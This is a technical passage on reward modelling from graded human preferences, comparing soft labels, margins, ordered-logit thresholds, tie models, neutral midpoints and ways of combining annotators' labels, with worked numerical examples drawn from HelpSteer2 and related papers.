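The probabilities rise in equal steps of 0.10, but the last step in reward is about two and a half times the first. The curve S flattens near 1, so a given gain in probability requires a larger gain in reward there. Equal steps in reward from the same lowest target would require probabilities of about 0.65, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.92. A developer who wants equal steps has to choose whether to make them equal in probability or in reward.

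In the three-annotator example, the strong label sets A's target probability at 0.95 and each weak label sets it at 0.25. Their average is 0.483, so the best d is log(0.483/0.517) = −0.07, which is almost a tie. Even raising the strong target to its maximum of 1 would only bring the average to 0.5, an exact tie.

Gunter and colleagues describe the target probabilities as hyperparameters, meaning settings the developer chooses. Testing them as probabilities would require knowing how often other annotators agree with a label of each strength. In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), a later report from the company, graders' preferences differed on about 20 to 30 percent of the sampled data, but this overall rate is not enough to validate four separate targets.

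Developers can also estimate the probability from votes, without assigning numbers to the labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes using the fraction of sampled binary votes that favour a response as the soft label. In the example that fraction is one third, which again gives d = −0.69. The distances between rewards then depend only on how many annotators agree, not on the preference strengths they reported.

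### When a soft label is an unbiased vote

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, state a condition that would justify soft labels. They give each label a number Z between 0 and 1, with higher numbers favouring A. They then assume that, for every prompt and pair of responses,

average of Z over annotators = share of the population that prefers A

The assumption here is that the average label equals the share of people who prefer response A. With only two labels, 0 and 1, this is the usual assumption that a randomly chosen annotator's vote represents the population without bias. With more labels, it also constrains how annotators use them, although Liu and colleagues consider this general version no stricter. For example, if everyone finds A slightly better and that label has the value 0.75, the average label is 0.75 even though 100 percent of people prefer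 A, so the assumption fails.

The three-annotator example also violates the condition if the whole population splits the same way, because one third of people would prefer A while Apple's soft labels would average 0.483. The condition can hold only if the labels reflect how many people prefer A, but annotators usually report how strongly they themselves prefer it.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of the population would prefer that response. The label would then have a defined numerical value, but annotators would have to predict other people's opinions. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Averaging works this well only if people's errors cancel out, and it cannot correct a mistake that most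 annotators share.

Rounding poses another difficulty. If 90 percent of people prefer A and the nearest labels are 0.75 and 1, the condition holds if 40 percent of annotators choose 0.75 and 60 percent choose 1, because the labels then average 0.9. Liu and colleagues prove that a suitable division always exists when the labels run from 0 to 1. But if every annotator correctly estimated 90 percent and chose the closest label, the average would be 1 instead of 0.9.

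If the condition holds, finer labels have a statistical advantage. In an unlimited sample, they lead to the same average loss as binary labels, but they contain less random variation, so a model trained on a limited sample is less prone to fit noise. For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used another reward model to generate labels that satisfy the condition. They set the slight preferences at 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0.25 and 0.75. Raising the target from 0.75 to 0.8 increases the implied reward difference by about a quarter, from 1.10 to 1.39.

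### Learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues criticise margins, weights and soft labels because developers choose the numbers by hand, without modelling how annotators produce graded labels. They propose ordered logit instead, which resembles the ordered-probit model described earlier but applies to the difference between two responses and assumes logistic rather than normal noise.

With seven labels from −3 to +3, there are six thresholds: τ₋₃, τ₋₂, τ₋₁, τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃. The annotator's impression is d plus noise, so for the labels in the example,

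P(+3) = S(d − τ₃)

P(−1) = S(d − τ₋₂) − S(d − τ₋₁)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the annotator's label. Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together, so the developer does not have to choose the width of each label's band. Afsharrad and colleagues keep the thresholds in order by having the model learn the positive gaps between them.

To see what the loss does with the three labels, suppose that the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5. The slope is zero when

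S(2.5 − d) = 2 [S(d + 0.5) + S(d + 1.5) − 1]

and the solution is about d = 0.05, slightly in favour of A. Moving the outermost threshold from 2.5 to 4 raises it only to 0.13, and no value of that threshold can raise it above about 0.16. A single extreme label therefore has limited influence, unlike in the squared-error loss. The other thresholds matter more. With thresholds of ±1, ±2 and ±3, which are still one unit apart on each side of zero, the best d is −0.38 and B wins.

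Afsharrad and colleagues also adapt the all-threshold loss, which has no full probability model behind it. It adds up a binary loss for every threshold, each depending on whether d is on the correct side:

L = Σ −log S(±(d − τ))

The sign is plus for thresholds below the annotator's label and minus for those above it. The published formula places positive labels one threshold lower than the ordered-logit formula does, but the calculation here uses the ordered-logit placement for both. With thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, the best d is 0.37.

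This is close to the squared-error result because, when the thresholds are fixed, the loss depends on the labels only through the average number of thresholds they lie above. The +3 label lies above all six and each −1 label lies above two, so the average is 10/3. The best d is the one at which ordered logit predicts this average. The thresholds determine how the average translates into a reward difference, but any two sets of labels with the same average give the same d.

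Ordinal models of graded comparisons are much older than reward models. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes how Alan Agresti adapted two ordinal models to paired comparisons in 1992. One of them uses thresholds in this way, and with three labels and logistic noise it reduces to Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of Bradley-Terry.

Liu and colleagues consider that extension unnecessary because a reward model only has to capture the general direction of human preferences, whereas a football forecaster needs the probability of a draw. They add that a version with five labels would have several parameters that are hard to tune together, but learning the thresholds during training largely solves this problem. Whether their first objection holds depends on what the reward is for, since a developer who cares only about rankings may not need to predict the labels at all.

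### Why the sign changes

The table lists the size of the loss gradient from each kind of label at d = 0. One strong label favors A and two weak labels oppose it, so A gets the higher reward only when the ratio of the strong gradient to the weak one exceeds 2. Both threshold losses use thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5.

| Loss | Push from +3 | Push from −1 | Ratio | Best d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
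| Binary Bradley-Terry | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.69 |
| Margins 3 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.3 | −1.03 |
| Weights 1.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 | −0.29 |
| Soft labels 0.95 and 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.8 | −0.07 |
| Ordered logit | 0.92 | 0.44 | 2.1 | +0.05 |
| Squared error | 6.00 | 2.00 | 3.0 | +0.33 |
| All-threshold | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 | +0.37 |
| Weights 3 and 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 | +0.41 |

The three labels don't determine the correct ratio. A developer who wants the response that most people prefer has a reason to keep the ratio at 1. One who wants to give more weight to strong preferences needs a higher ratio and has to justify its size. This example was chosen because the annotators disagree about which response is better. When they agree, every loss in the table gives the better response the higher reward, and the spacing affects only the size of the difference.

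### Where Bradley-Terry gets its distances

Developers who use only binary labels don't have to assign numbers to preference strengths, but the distances between the resulting rewards still seem meaningful. A reward difference of 2, for example, appears to be twice a difference of 1. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces these distances to an assumption about noise.

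In their derivation, each response has a fixed true reward. An annotator adds a personal bias to each reward and chooses the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability that A wins is S(d). If it follows a normal distribution, the result is instead the model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in 1927.

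The two models convert the same votes into different reward gaps. Suppose 75 percent of annotators prefer the better response in one pair and 99 percent do in another. Under logistic noise, the gaps are 1.10 and 4.60, so the second is 4.2 times the first. Under normal noise, they are 0.67 and 2.33, so the second is 3.4 times the first. Rescaling the rewards does not change these ratios. The votes alone are enough to tell which gap is larger, but how much larger depends on the noise distribution the model assumes.

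Chains of comparisons could in principle show whether logistic or normal noise fits better. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, logistic noise implies that A beats C 90 percent of the time, and normal noise implies 91 percent. Telling these apart would take thousands of votes on the same pair of responses. Sun and colleagues point out that each response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison, and the reward model has to generalise from other responses.

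The derivation also assumes the noise is equally large for every pair. If a true difference of 2 has twice the usual noise, A wins 73 percent of the time instead of 88 percent, and the Bradley-Terry model estimates a difference of 1. The estimated distance thus depends on both the size of the difference and how consistently annotators perceive it. If two responses are identical except for a typing error in one, nearly everyone might prefer the clean version. That would give it a large reward advantage, even though most would call it only slightly better.

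Sun and colleagues argue that the choice of distribution is not critical because a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That argument suits a system that picks the highest-scoring of several responses, but it is less convincing for REINFORCE, where the size of a reward affects the update.

Ordered logit relies on the same kind of noise assumption. Suppose two responses are equally good, and 20 percent of annotators label the first "slightly better", 15 percent "better" and 5 percent "much better". Another 20 percent call the pair a tie, and the rest favour the second response in the same proportions. Under logistic noise, the positive thresholds are 0.41, 1.39 and 2.94, so the band for "better" is 59 percent wider than the one for "slightly better". Under normal noise, they are 0.25, 0.84 and 1.64, and the band is only 37 percent wider. The data affect the learned spacing,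 but that spacing is measured in units of the assumed noise.

### Why the thresholds need a penalty

A further problem with learning rewards and thresholds together is that scaling both up can lower the loss without changing their order or relative spacing. Suppose an annotator labels A "slightly better", the thresholds on either side of that label are 0.5 and 1.5, and the model's reward difference d is 1. The difference is in the correct band, but because of the noise the model gives the label a probability of only 0.24, for a loss of 1.41. Multiplying d and both thresholds by 2 raises the probability to 0.46 and lowers the loss to 0.77. Multiplying the original values by 10 lowers the loss to 0.01, because the noise is now small relative to the width of the band.

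Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this holds in general for both of their losses. If every training label falls in its correct band, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always reduces the loss. The loss approaches zero as that number grows, so no finite solution is best. Binary Bradley-Terry has a similar weakness, since scaling up the rewards always reduces the loss once the model ranks every training pair correctly.

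The theorem does not apply when labels conflict. No single d can lie in the bands for both +3 and −1, and when d lies outside a label's band, the loss from that label eventually grows in proportion to the stretching. Conflicts among the three annotators' separate labels therefore limit the stretching. But if developers first combine the labels into one per pair, a large model may be able to fit nearly all of them.

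To prevent unlimited growth, Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

λ × (sum of the squared thresholds)

In a run without the λ term, the thresholds kept growing throughout training, especially the outermost ones. With λ = 1 they settled within the first 100,000 steps, and with λ = 0.1 more slowly. The rewards also stabilised, because they have to fit between the thresholds. Values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best.

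A threshold of 2.5 adds 25 times as much to the penalty as a threshold of 0.5, so a stronger penalty tends to pull the outer thresholds inwards and narrow the bands between them. Developers who use ordered logit therefore still influence the spacing through λ, although they no longer choose it directly.

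## Whether the neutral midpoint is a real zero

Coding the middle label as 0 assumes that annotators who choose it lean neither way. Survey researchers have tested this assumption directly.

### What people mean by a middle answer

In 1947 Louis Guttman and Edward Suchman proposed a way to find the zero point of an attitude without relying on the wording of the labels. They asked people for an opinion and then asked how strongly they felt about it. Feeling is usually strong at both extremes and weakest somewhere in between, and they took the weakest point as the boundary between favourable and unfavourable opinions. This point may not fall on the middle label. If annotators felt least strongly about responses they rated "mostly helpful", the zero of the helpfulness scale would be at 3, not 2.

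A middle answer often means that the person has no opinion, but this method treats it as a sign of a neutral one. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) surveyed about 3,100 people in Britain, asking each person one question about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Those who chose "neither/nor" then had to say whether their opinion was right in the middle or they had no real opinion. Depending on the question, 13 to 26 percent of the middle answers were neutral, and 69 to 84 percent were a hidden "don't know". In a follow-up survey on two of the questions, offering a "don't know" option did not reduce the number of middle answers.

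The hidden "don't knows" also affected an ordered logit analysis of attitudes to the Commission. Men and people interested in politics seemed more favourable to it, but neither difference was significant once Sturgis and colleagues removed those answers, partly because this shrank the sample. An ordinal model doesn't require equal steps between labels, but it still requires the middle label to belong between its neighbours.

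Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009) read middle answers differently. They asked people who had chosen the midpoint which way they leaned, found that the extra answers did not improve the measurement, and concluded that these people belonged at the midpoint. Sturgis and colleagues reply that this tests for hidden leanings but not for missing opinions. Their own study deliberately used obscure topics, so its percentages are probably near the upper end.

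Annotators have just read the responses they are judging, so they are more likely to have an opinion. But they may be unable to check a proof or code, and the 0 label in Afsharrad and colleagues' scheme covers both "about equal" and "unsure". According to *Mismatching middle options* (2020), a midpoint can also indicate ambivalence, as when one response is more accurate and the other is easier to follow.

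Clearer labels can separate some of these meanings. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) has an AI model compare videos of robots and instructs it to declare a tie only if both videos "genuinely show the same level of task completion". Annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could choose "Tie" for equally good responses or "Both bad / cannot judge". The second label still doesn't distinguish responses the annotator judged to be bad from responses the annotator could not judge.

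### Zero on a scale for single responses

For absolute ratings, the choice of zero usually has no effect on the fine-tuned model. Recoding 1 to 5 as −2 to +2 lowers every squared-error reward by 3. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best fine-tuned model gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Lowering all rewards by 3 multiplies each of these terms by exp(−3/β), which cancels when the probabilities for a prompt are scaled to add up to 1. A shift that differs between prompts cancels in the same way.

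The zero matters when a developer compares a reward with a fixed number, for example by keeping only responses with a positive reward. It can also matter when training uses a fixed set of responses instead of new ones from the model. One experiment in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. Changing these to 2 and 0 would keep the same difference between them, but training would no longer push directly against the rejected responses.

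Ethayarajh and colleagues' main method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs no pairs, only responses marked desirable or undesirable. To use ratings, they suggest treating scores above a cut-off as desirable and scores below it as undesirable. On the helpfulness scale, where 2 means "partly helpful", a cut-off between 1 and 2 would teach the model to produce partly helpful responses, and a cut-off between 2 and 3 would teach it to avoid them. They also suggest giving extreme scores more weight, which requires deciding how far each label lies from the cut-off.

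KTO has a second zero, which comes from the language model instead of the annotators. As in DPO, the reward of a response measures how far its probability has moved during training:

r = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

KTO compares this reward with a reference point z₀ and assigns the response a value:

desirable: λ_D S(β(r − z₀))

undesirable: λ_U S(β(z₀ − r))

Training raises these values, weighted by λ_D and λ_U, which are both 1 by default. The idea comes from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO that point, z₀, is the average of r over the model's own responses, which is the KL divergence from the starting model. If training raises the reward of a desirable response only by changing the model's behaviour broadly, z₀ rises too and the value barely improves.

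Sampling new responses to compute z₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from mismatched pairs. They match the first prompt in a small batch with the second response, the second prompt with the third response, and so on. They average r over these pairs and replace a negative average with 0. The correct pairs would give a poor estimate because their responses are often unusually good or bad. If the starting model has already trained on the desirable responses, they advise setting z₀ to 0.

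The reference point z₀ mainly determines which examples have the most influence on training. S is steepest where r equals z₀, and less than a fifth as steep where β(r − z₀) is 3 or −3, so examples far from the reference point, including some that are probably mislabelled, have little effect. Removing z₀ lowered one model's score from 53.5 to 49.5 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and from 52.6 to 49.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, but had almost no effect on two other benchmarks.

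Comparisons cannot determine this kind of zero. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and −1, with z₀ = 0 and β = 1. Their values as desirable responses are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 2 to both rewards raises the values to 0.95 and 0.73, but the Bradley-Terry probability that the first response wins stays at 0.88. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove more generally that, with the reference point fixed, rewards that imply the same preferences and the same best model can imply different values.

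### Swapping the two responses

In graded comparisons, the form of the question makes "about equal" a zero, because it is the only label that should stay the same when the two responses swap places.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove a corresponding result for ordered logit. Their premise is that label k is as likely at a reward difference of d as label −k is at −d, for every k and d. It follows that the thresholds mirror each other:

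τ₋ₖ = −τₖ

The probability of label k or higher at difference d is S(d − τₖ), and the probability of label −k or lower at difference −d is S(d + τ₋ₖ). These probabilities are equal for every d only if τ₋ₖ = −τₖ. In that case, the "about equal" band runs from −τ₁ to τ₁, centred on zero. The other bands can still be uneven, so a comparison scale can have a true zero without equal steps.

A bias towards the response shown second moves the neutral midpoint away from zero. Suppose the innermost thresholds are ±0.5 and the bias adds 0.3 to the annotator's impression of B, which is shown second. This has the same effect as raising every threshold by 0.3. The middle band then runs from −0.2 to 0.8, so "about equal" tends to mean that A is slightly better. If the two responses were identical, 31 percent of annotators would prefer the first, 45 percent would prefer the second and 24 percent would call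 a tie.

Showing pairs in random order restores the symmetry on average, although individual labels remain biased. Statisticians can also estimate the bias. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes Bradley-Terry models that include a term for home-field advantage in sport, both with and without ties. Ordered logit with independent thresholds can similarly absorb the bias, provided the sign of each label records which response came first.

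The evidence so far suggests that the symmetry is a reasonable approximation. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found minimal left-right bias among voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Afsharrad and colleagues found that mirrored thresholds usually did better on benchmarks than independent ones, which they take as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. This evidence is weaker, because mirroring also halves the number of thresholds to learn and so reduces overfitting.

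Symmetry can hold even when some annotators choose "about equal" because they cannot judge the pair. Suppose the true difference d is 2 and the innermost thresholds are ±0.5, so that 11 percent of annotators who understand the responses call a tie. If half of all annotators cannot judge the pair and choose "about equal", ties rise to 55 percent. These annotators would do the same with the responses swapped, so the ratings remain symmetric. But with the same thresholds, the best-fitting d falls from 2 to 0.64. The label is no longer good evidence that the difference is small, even though it is still centred on zero.

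### Ways of handling ties

Two older models of ties give "about equal" a range of reward differences. In the Rao-Kupper model, annotators call a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold α:

P(A preferred) = S(d − α)

P(B preferred) = S(−d − α)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. This is ordered logit with three labels and thresholds at ±α. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, compare it with Davidson's 1970 model, which keeps the odds of A against B at exp(d) regardless of how often annotators call a tie:

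P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2))

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. The probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

Suppose 50 of 100 annotators prefer A, 20 prefer B and 30 find them about equal. The table shows the reward difference that best fits these votes under each treatment.

| Treatment of the 30 ties | Best d |
|---|---|
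| Forbid them, and undecided annotators guess | 0.62 |
| Label them 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Rao-Kupper or ordered logit, width fitted | 0.69 |
| Drop them | 0.92 |
| Davidson, width fitted | 0.92 |
| Rao-Kupper, width fixed at α = log 5 | 1.24 |

If developers drop ties, d depends only on the odds of 50 to 20, as it does in Davidson's model. This does not distort the reward if annotators follow that model. If they follow Rao and Kupper's, dropping ties exaggerates d by up to α, because it removes the annotators who saw little difference.

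Dropping can also remove a pair from the data entirely. Annotators for the *EditScore* (2025) benchmark of edited images sorted five images into tiers, and the developers discarded comparisons within a tier. In training, such a rule would leave no direct evidence that two images should have similar rewards. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a plain Bradley-Terry model often gives tied videos clearly different rewards, while under a Rao-Kupper model the differences cluster near zero.

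Some developers discard weak preferences as well. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days. They favoured the same response in 74 percent of cases where they had first called it "much better", but in only 59 percent where they had called it "slightly better". The tests of reward models therefore used only the "much better" pairs.

Forbidding ties usually pulls rewards together. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and flip a coin when they have to break a tie. With θ = exp(α), a Bradley-Terry model trained on their choices learns the difference

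d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so it shrinks the difference. For small differences, the proportion lost is the square of the tie rate for equally good responses. If half of equally good pairs would be ties, small differences shrink by about a quarter. The loss never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.51 in this case, so large differences lose proportionally less. A true difference of 1 becomes 0.77, and a true difference of 4 becomes 3.51. Forbidding ties can therefore make the rewards unevenly spaced even though nobody has assigned numbers to the labels.

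The coin-flip assumption may be too pessimistic. HelpSteer2 annotators often agreed on a preference between responses with equal helpfulness ratings, so some forced choices carry information. In early survey experiments, Schuman and Presser found that removing a middle label barely changed the split between the two sides, although other researchers found changes. If the 30 undecided annotators split in the same proportion as everyone else, forbidding ties would give d = 0.92, the same as dropping the ties.

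Labelling a tie 0.5 gives the same best d as labelling it by coin flip, without the random variation. Liu and colleagues use this coding and object that dropping ties wastes data. The unbiasedness condition they proposed for soft labels requires that, where annotators are undecided, the people they represent would split evenly if they had to choose. For image editing, *EditReward* (2025) turns a tie into two training examples with opposite labels, because one image may follow the instructions better while the other looks better. With a single reward per image, however, the two examples have the same effect as two labels of 0.5, and the reward cannot show which image is better in which respect.

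Fixing the width of the tie band in advance can distort the estimated difference. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* and *Reward Lightning* (2026) both use a Rao-Kupper model with θ = 5, which implies that equally good videos tie two thirds of the time. In the example, 30 ties is low for a band this wide, so the estimated difference d rises to 1.24. Fitting the width avoids this, but a single width shared by all pairs can still be wrong for a pair that is unusually hard to judge.

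The models also differ in how strongly a tie pulls two rewards together. At d = 2, the slope of the loss is 0.38 for a label of 0.5. If equal pairs tie half the time, the slope is 0.67 under Rao-Kupper and 0.23 under Davidson. Chen, Yang and colleagues tried both models in DPO for translation and summarisation. Adding nearly equal pairs to ordinary DPO, with one response marked as the winner, lowered task performance and kept the trained model closer to its starting point. With either model of ties, they could add these pairs without the same loss of performance.

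### Both good or both bad

A reward difference of zero does not show whether two responses are equally good or equally bad. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for these cases, and Frick and colleagues use the second one to give the scores an absolute zero. They add an imaginary bad model with a score of 0. If the real models have scores a and b for a prompt, then

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

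Two models that each score 2 have a 6 percent chance of this vote, and two that each score −1 have a 58 percent chance, even though the difference between the scores is 0 in both cases.

Developers can also lose this distinction when they construct ties from absolute labels. In *SoliReward* (2025), annotators labelled videos good or bad one at a time, based on problems such as deformed bodies. Two bad videos may be bad to very different degrees, so calling them a tie is often wrong. Adding 150,000 ties between bad videos to the training data lowered the reward model's accuracy and made people in the generated videos look less realistic. The better version kept only ties between good videos.

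An absolute zero also depends on annotators' standards, which can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs that appeared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. The same voters became harsher over time, so new voters don't fully explain the rise. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

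A "good" or "bad" label for KTO may therefore change meaning from year to year, even while comparisons stay stable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend having people judge some unchanged models in every period as a reference. When they used votes on other models to estimate the drift, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

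## How annotators use the scales and how their labels are combined

Annotators' standards differ from person to person and from year to year, and developers usually combine several people's labels before training. Annotation records give some evidence of how far apart annotators consider the labels to be, and can also show where combining the labels relies on treating them as equally spaced.

### What annotation records show about spacing

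In HelpSteer2-Preference, the comparisons have a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. This is weak evidence that both scales have equal steps, because uneven spacing barely changes a correlation. Suppose that "much better" should count as 6 instead of 3, which makes the last step four times as large as the others. The codes from −3 to 3 would still have a correlation of 0.96 with the corrected values if all seven were equally common. The 0.90 correlation also compares one human scale with another, so it would stay high if annotators stretched both in the same places. Even with this correlation, annotators showed consistent preferences in 45.5 percent of equally rated pairs.

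More detailed figures don't settle the question either. Wang and colleagues report that 58.0 percent of slight preferences came with a rating difference of 1, and 93.4 percent of strong preferences with a difference of 3 or 4. In 7.4 percent of samples the ratings differed but the combined comparison showed no preference, probably because the annotators disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 4, a difference of 3 or more means that one response got 0 or 1 and the other got 3 or 4. Strong preferences therefore nearly always span the middle of the scale, so they are little evidence of whether the step from 0 to 1 equals the step from 3 to 4. A more direct check would compare pairs rated 1 and 0 with pairs rated 4 and 3. If the two steps are equal, annotators should report a slight preference equally often in both groups.

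Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) found in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that stronger preference labels predict agreement between annotators. They used HelpSteer3, a later and larger NVIDIA dataset, holding out one annotator's label at a time and keeping the cases in which the remaining annotators all favoured the same response. When those annotators' average strength was at most 1.5, the held-out annotator agreed with them in 96.35 percent of 3,236 cases. When it was higher, the held-out annotator agreed in all 3,929 cases. Khorasani and colleagues do not conclude from this that the steps on the scale are equal.

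Filtering may partly explain the perfect agreement. If HelpSteer3 excludes pairs whose labels span more than two points, as HelpSteer2-Preference does, it cannot include a pair where two annotators label one response "better" and a third prefers the other. Agreement can be much lower elsewhere, even between one person's repeated labels. It was 68.0 percent overall in the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

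Ordinal models estimate the spacing between labels more directly. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted diagnosis, fitted a cumulative link mixed model to ratings on a nine-label scale. The bands for labels 2 to 8 have widths of 1.53, 1.19, 1.03, 0.96, 0.96, 1.07 and 1.41. The middle labels are almost evenly spaced, but the bands for labels 2 and 8 are about 50 to 60 percent wider than the narrowest. Equal steps would therefore be a fair approximation here for ordinary responses but a poor one for very good or very bad ones. These widths again depend on the noise distribution the model assumes.

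Some annotators hardly use the middle of a scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), annotators rated research questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding, and over 85 percent of the ratings were 1 or 5. A scale used this way is close to a yes-or-no question, so the spacing of the inner labels has little effect on training.

### From several labels to one

For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people compared each pair. Wang and colleagues then reduced their answers to a single label in five steps.

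| Step | What it assumes about the labels |
|---|---|
| Keep the three labels closest to one another | Distances between labels are comparable |
| Drop the pair if these three span more than two points (10 percent of tasks) | Distances between labels are comparable |
| Take the mean | Equal steps |
| Round it to the nearest whole number | Equal steps, with cut-offs halfway between codes |
| Drop the pair if the result is 0 (22 percent of samples) | Equal steps, and a true zero |

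Keeping only the three closest labels can reverse a result. If positive numbers favour response A and five annotators give 1, 1, 1, −3 and −3, the three 1s are kept and the pair enters the data as "A slightly better" with perfect agreement. The mean of all five labels is −0.6, which favours B. The selection can also depend on how far apart −1 and 1 are. With labels of −1, 1, 1 and 3, the sets (−1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) both span two points. The first averages 0.33, which rounds to 0, so the developers drop the pair. The second averages 1.67 and becomes "better".

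Rounding the average can produce a strength that no annotator chose. If two annotators choose "slightly better" (1) and one chooses "much better" (3), the average is 1.67, which rounds to "better" (2). The median would be "slightly better", and the scaled Bradley-Terry loss would then give the pair half as much weight.

Annotators had no label for ties, so a combined label of 0 arises only from averaging. With three labels spanning at most two points, a 0 requires two annotators to slightly prefer one response and the third to slightly prefer the other. A majority vote would keep these pairs, whereas Wang and colleagues drop them as low-confidence data that could add noise. Dropping them is reasonable if the annotators were guessing, but a two-to-one split can also reflect a real difference in taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the general assumption that combining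 labels from annotators who disagree recovers a true signal, since some annotators may have had only a weak preference, or none.

After these steps, all the labels for each remaining pair favour the same response. Recoding the labels therefore can't change which response is preferred, as long as the recoding preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. But the assumption that the scale's steps are equal does affect which pairs are kept and how strong their labels are.

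Filtering also makes the agreement figures hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It squares the distance between two labels, so it also assumes equal steps between adjacent labels. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw comparisons, 0.843 after they selected and filtered labels, and 0.878 after they removed zeros. Wang and colleagues call the final figure strong and compare it favourably with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings.

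Much of this rise would occur even if the labels were random. Suppose three annotators choose among the six labels at random, so that kappa is 0. The filter keeps only the quarter of pairs in which all three happen to favour the same response. In the pairs that remain, the squared difference between two labels for the same pair averages 1.33, against 9.33 for labels from different pairs, which gives a kappa of 1 − 1.33/9.33 = 0.86. The raw figure shows that the real labels are far from random, but the filtered figure is a poor measure of how reliable the annotators were.

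The same effect appears when researchers sort data by agreement. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement was 0.70 overall, but it was necessarily 1.00 on the 58 percent of items where all five agreed, 0.39 where one person dissented and 0.04 on most of the rest.

HelpSteer2-Preference also has a small position bias. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. Most of the gap comes from slight preferences, which favoured the second response in 18.5 percent of pairs and the first in 14.8 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured whichever response they read last. In the separate helpfulness ratings, the second response also scored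 higher more often, in 39.3 percent of pairs against 33.9 percent for the first. This is consistent with stronger models having written more of the second responses, but reading order could have affected the ratings too.

### Means, medians and majorities

Absolute ratings also need combining, and the method can decide which response scores higher. Suppose three annotators rate response A 3, 3 and 3 and response B 1, 4 and 5, on a scale from 1 to 5. Recoding the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 3, 4, 4.5, 5 keeps their order but makes the step up from the lowest label the largest.

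| Combined label | A | B | A, recoded | B, recoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3.33 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Median | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Most common label | 3 | None | 4 | None |

B has the higher mean under the original codes, but A has the higher mean after recoding. B has the higher median both times, because an order-preserving recoding doesn't change which label is in the middle.

Squared-error training has the same weakness because it learns the mean label, whether developers average the labels first or train on each one separately. The only difference is that training on separate labels gives more weight to responses with more labels. With the original codes, a sufficiently flexible reward model scores A at 3 and B at 3.33, so fine-tuning favours B, but recoding the labels makes it favour A.

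Developers who want the median can take the middle label before training, or train on the absolute difference between reward and label, which the median minimises. Elangovan and colleagues use the median as the reference label for ordinal ratings. The median's main drawback is that it ignores how extreme the other labels are. B's median would still be 4 if the annotator who gave it a 1 had given it a 3, so a reward trained on the median does not reflect that one person found the response very bad. The median is also noisier than the mean. If impressions are normally distributed, the median of three has about 35 percent more variance than their mean. With an even number of annotators, the median can fall between two labels, and giving it a value then requires knowing the distance between them.

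A majority vote on which response is better uses only the order within each person's ratings, not the distances between labels, so it doesn't matter whether one annotator's 4 means the same as another's. If the same three people rated both responses in the order given, two rated B higher, so B wins. But this result doesn't account for the dissenter putting A two labels higher, and it treats a two-to-one split like a unanimous vote. Voting on the labels themselves works less well, since three annotators can easily choose three different labels, as they did for B.

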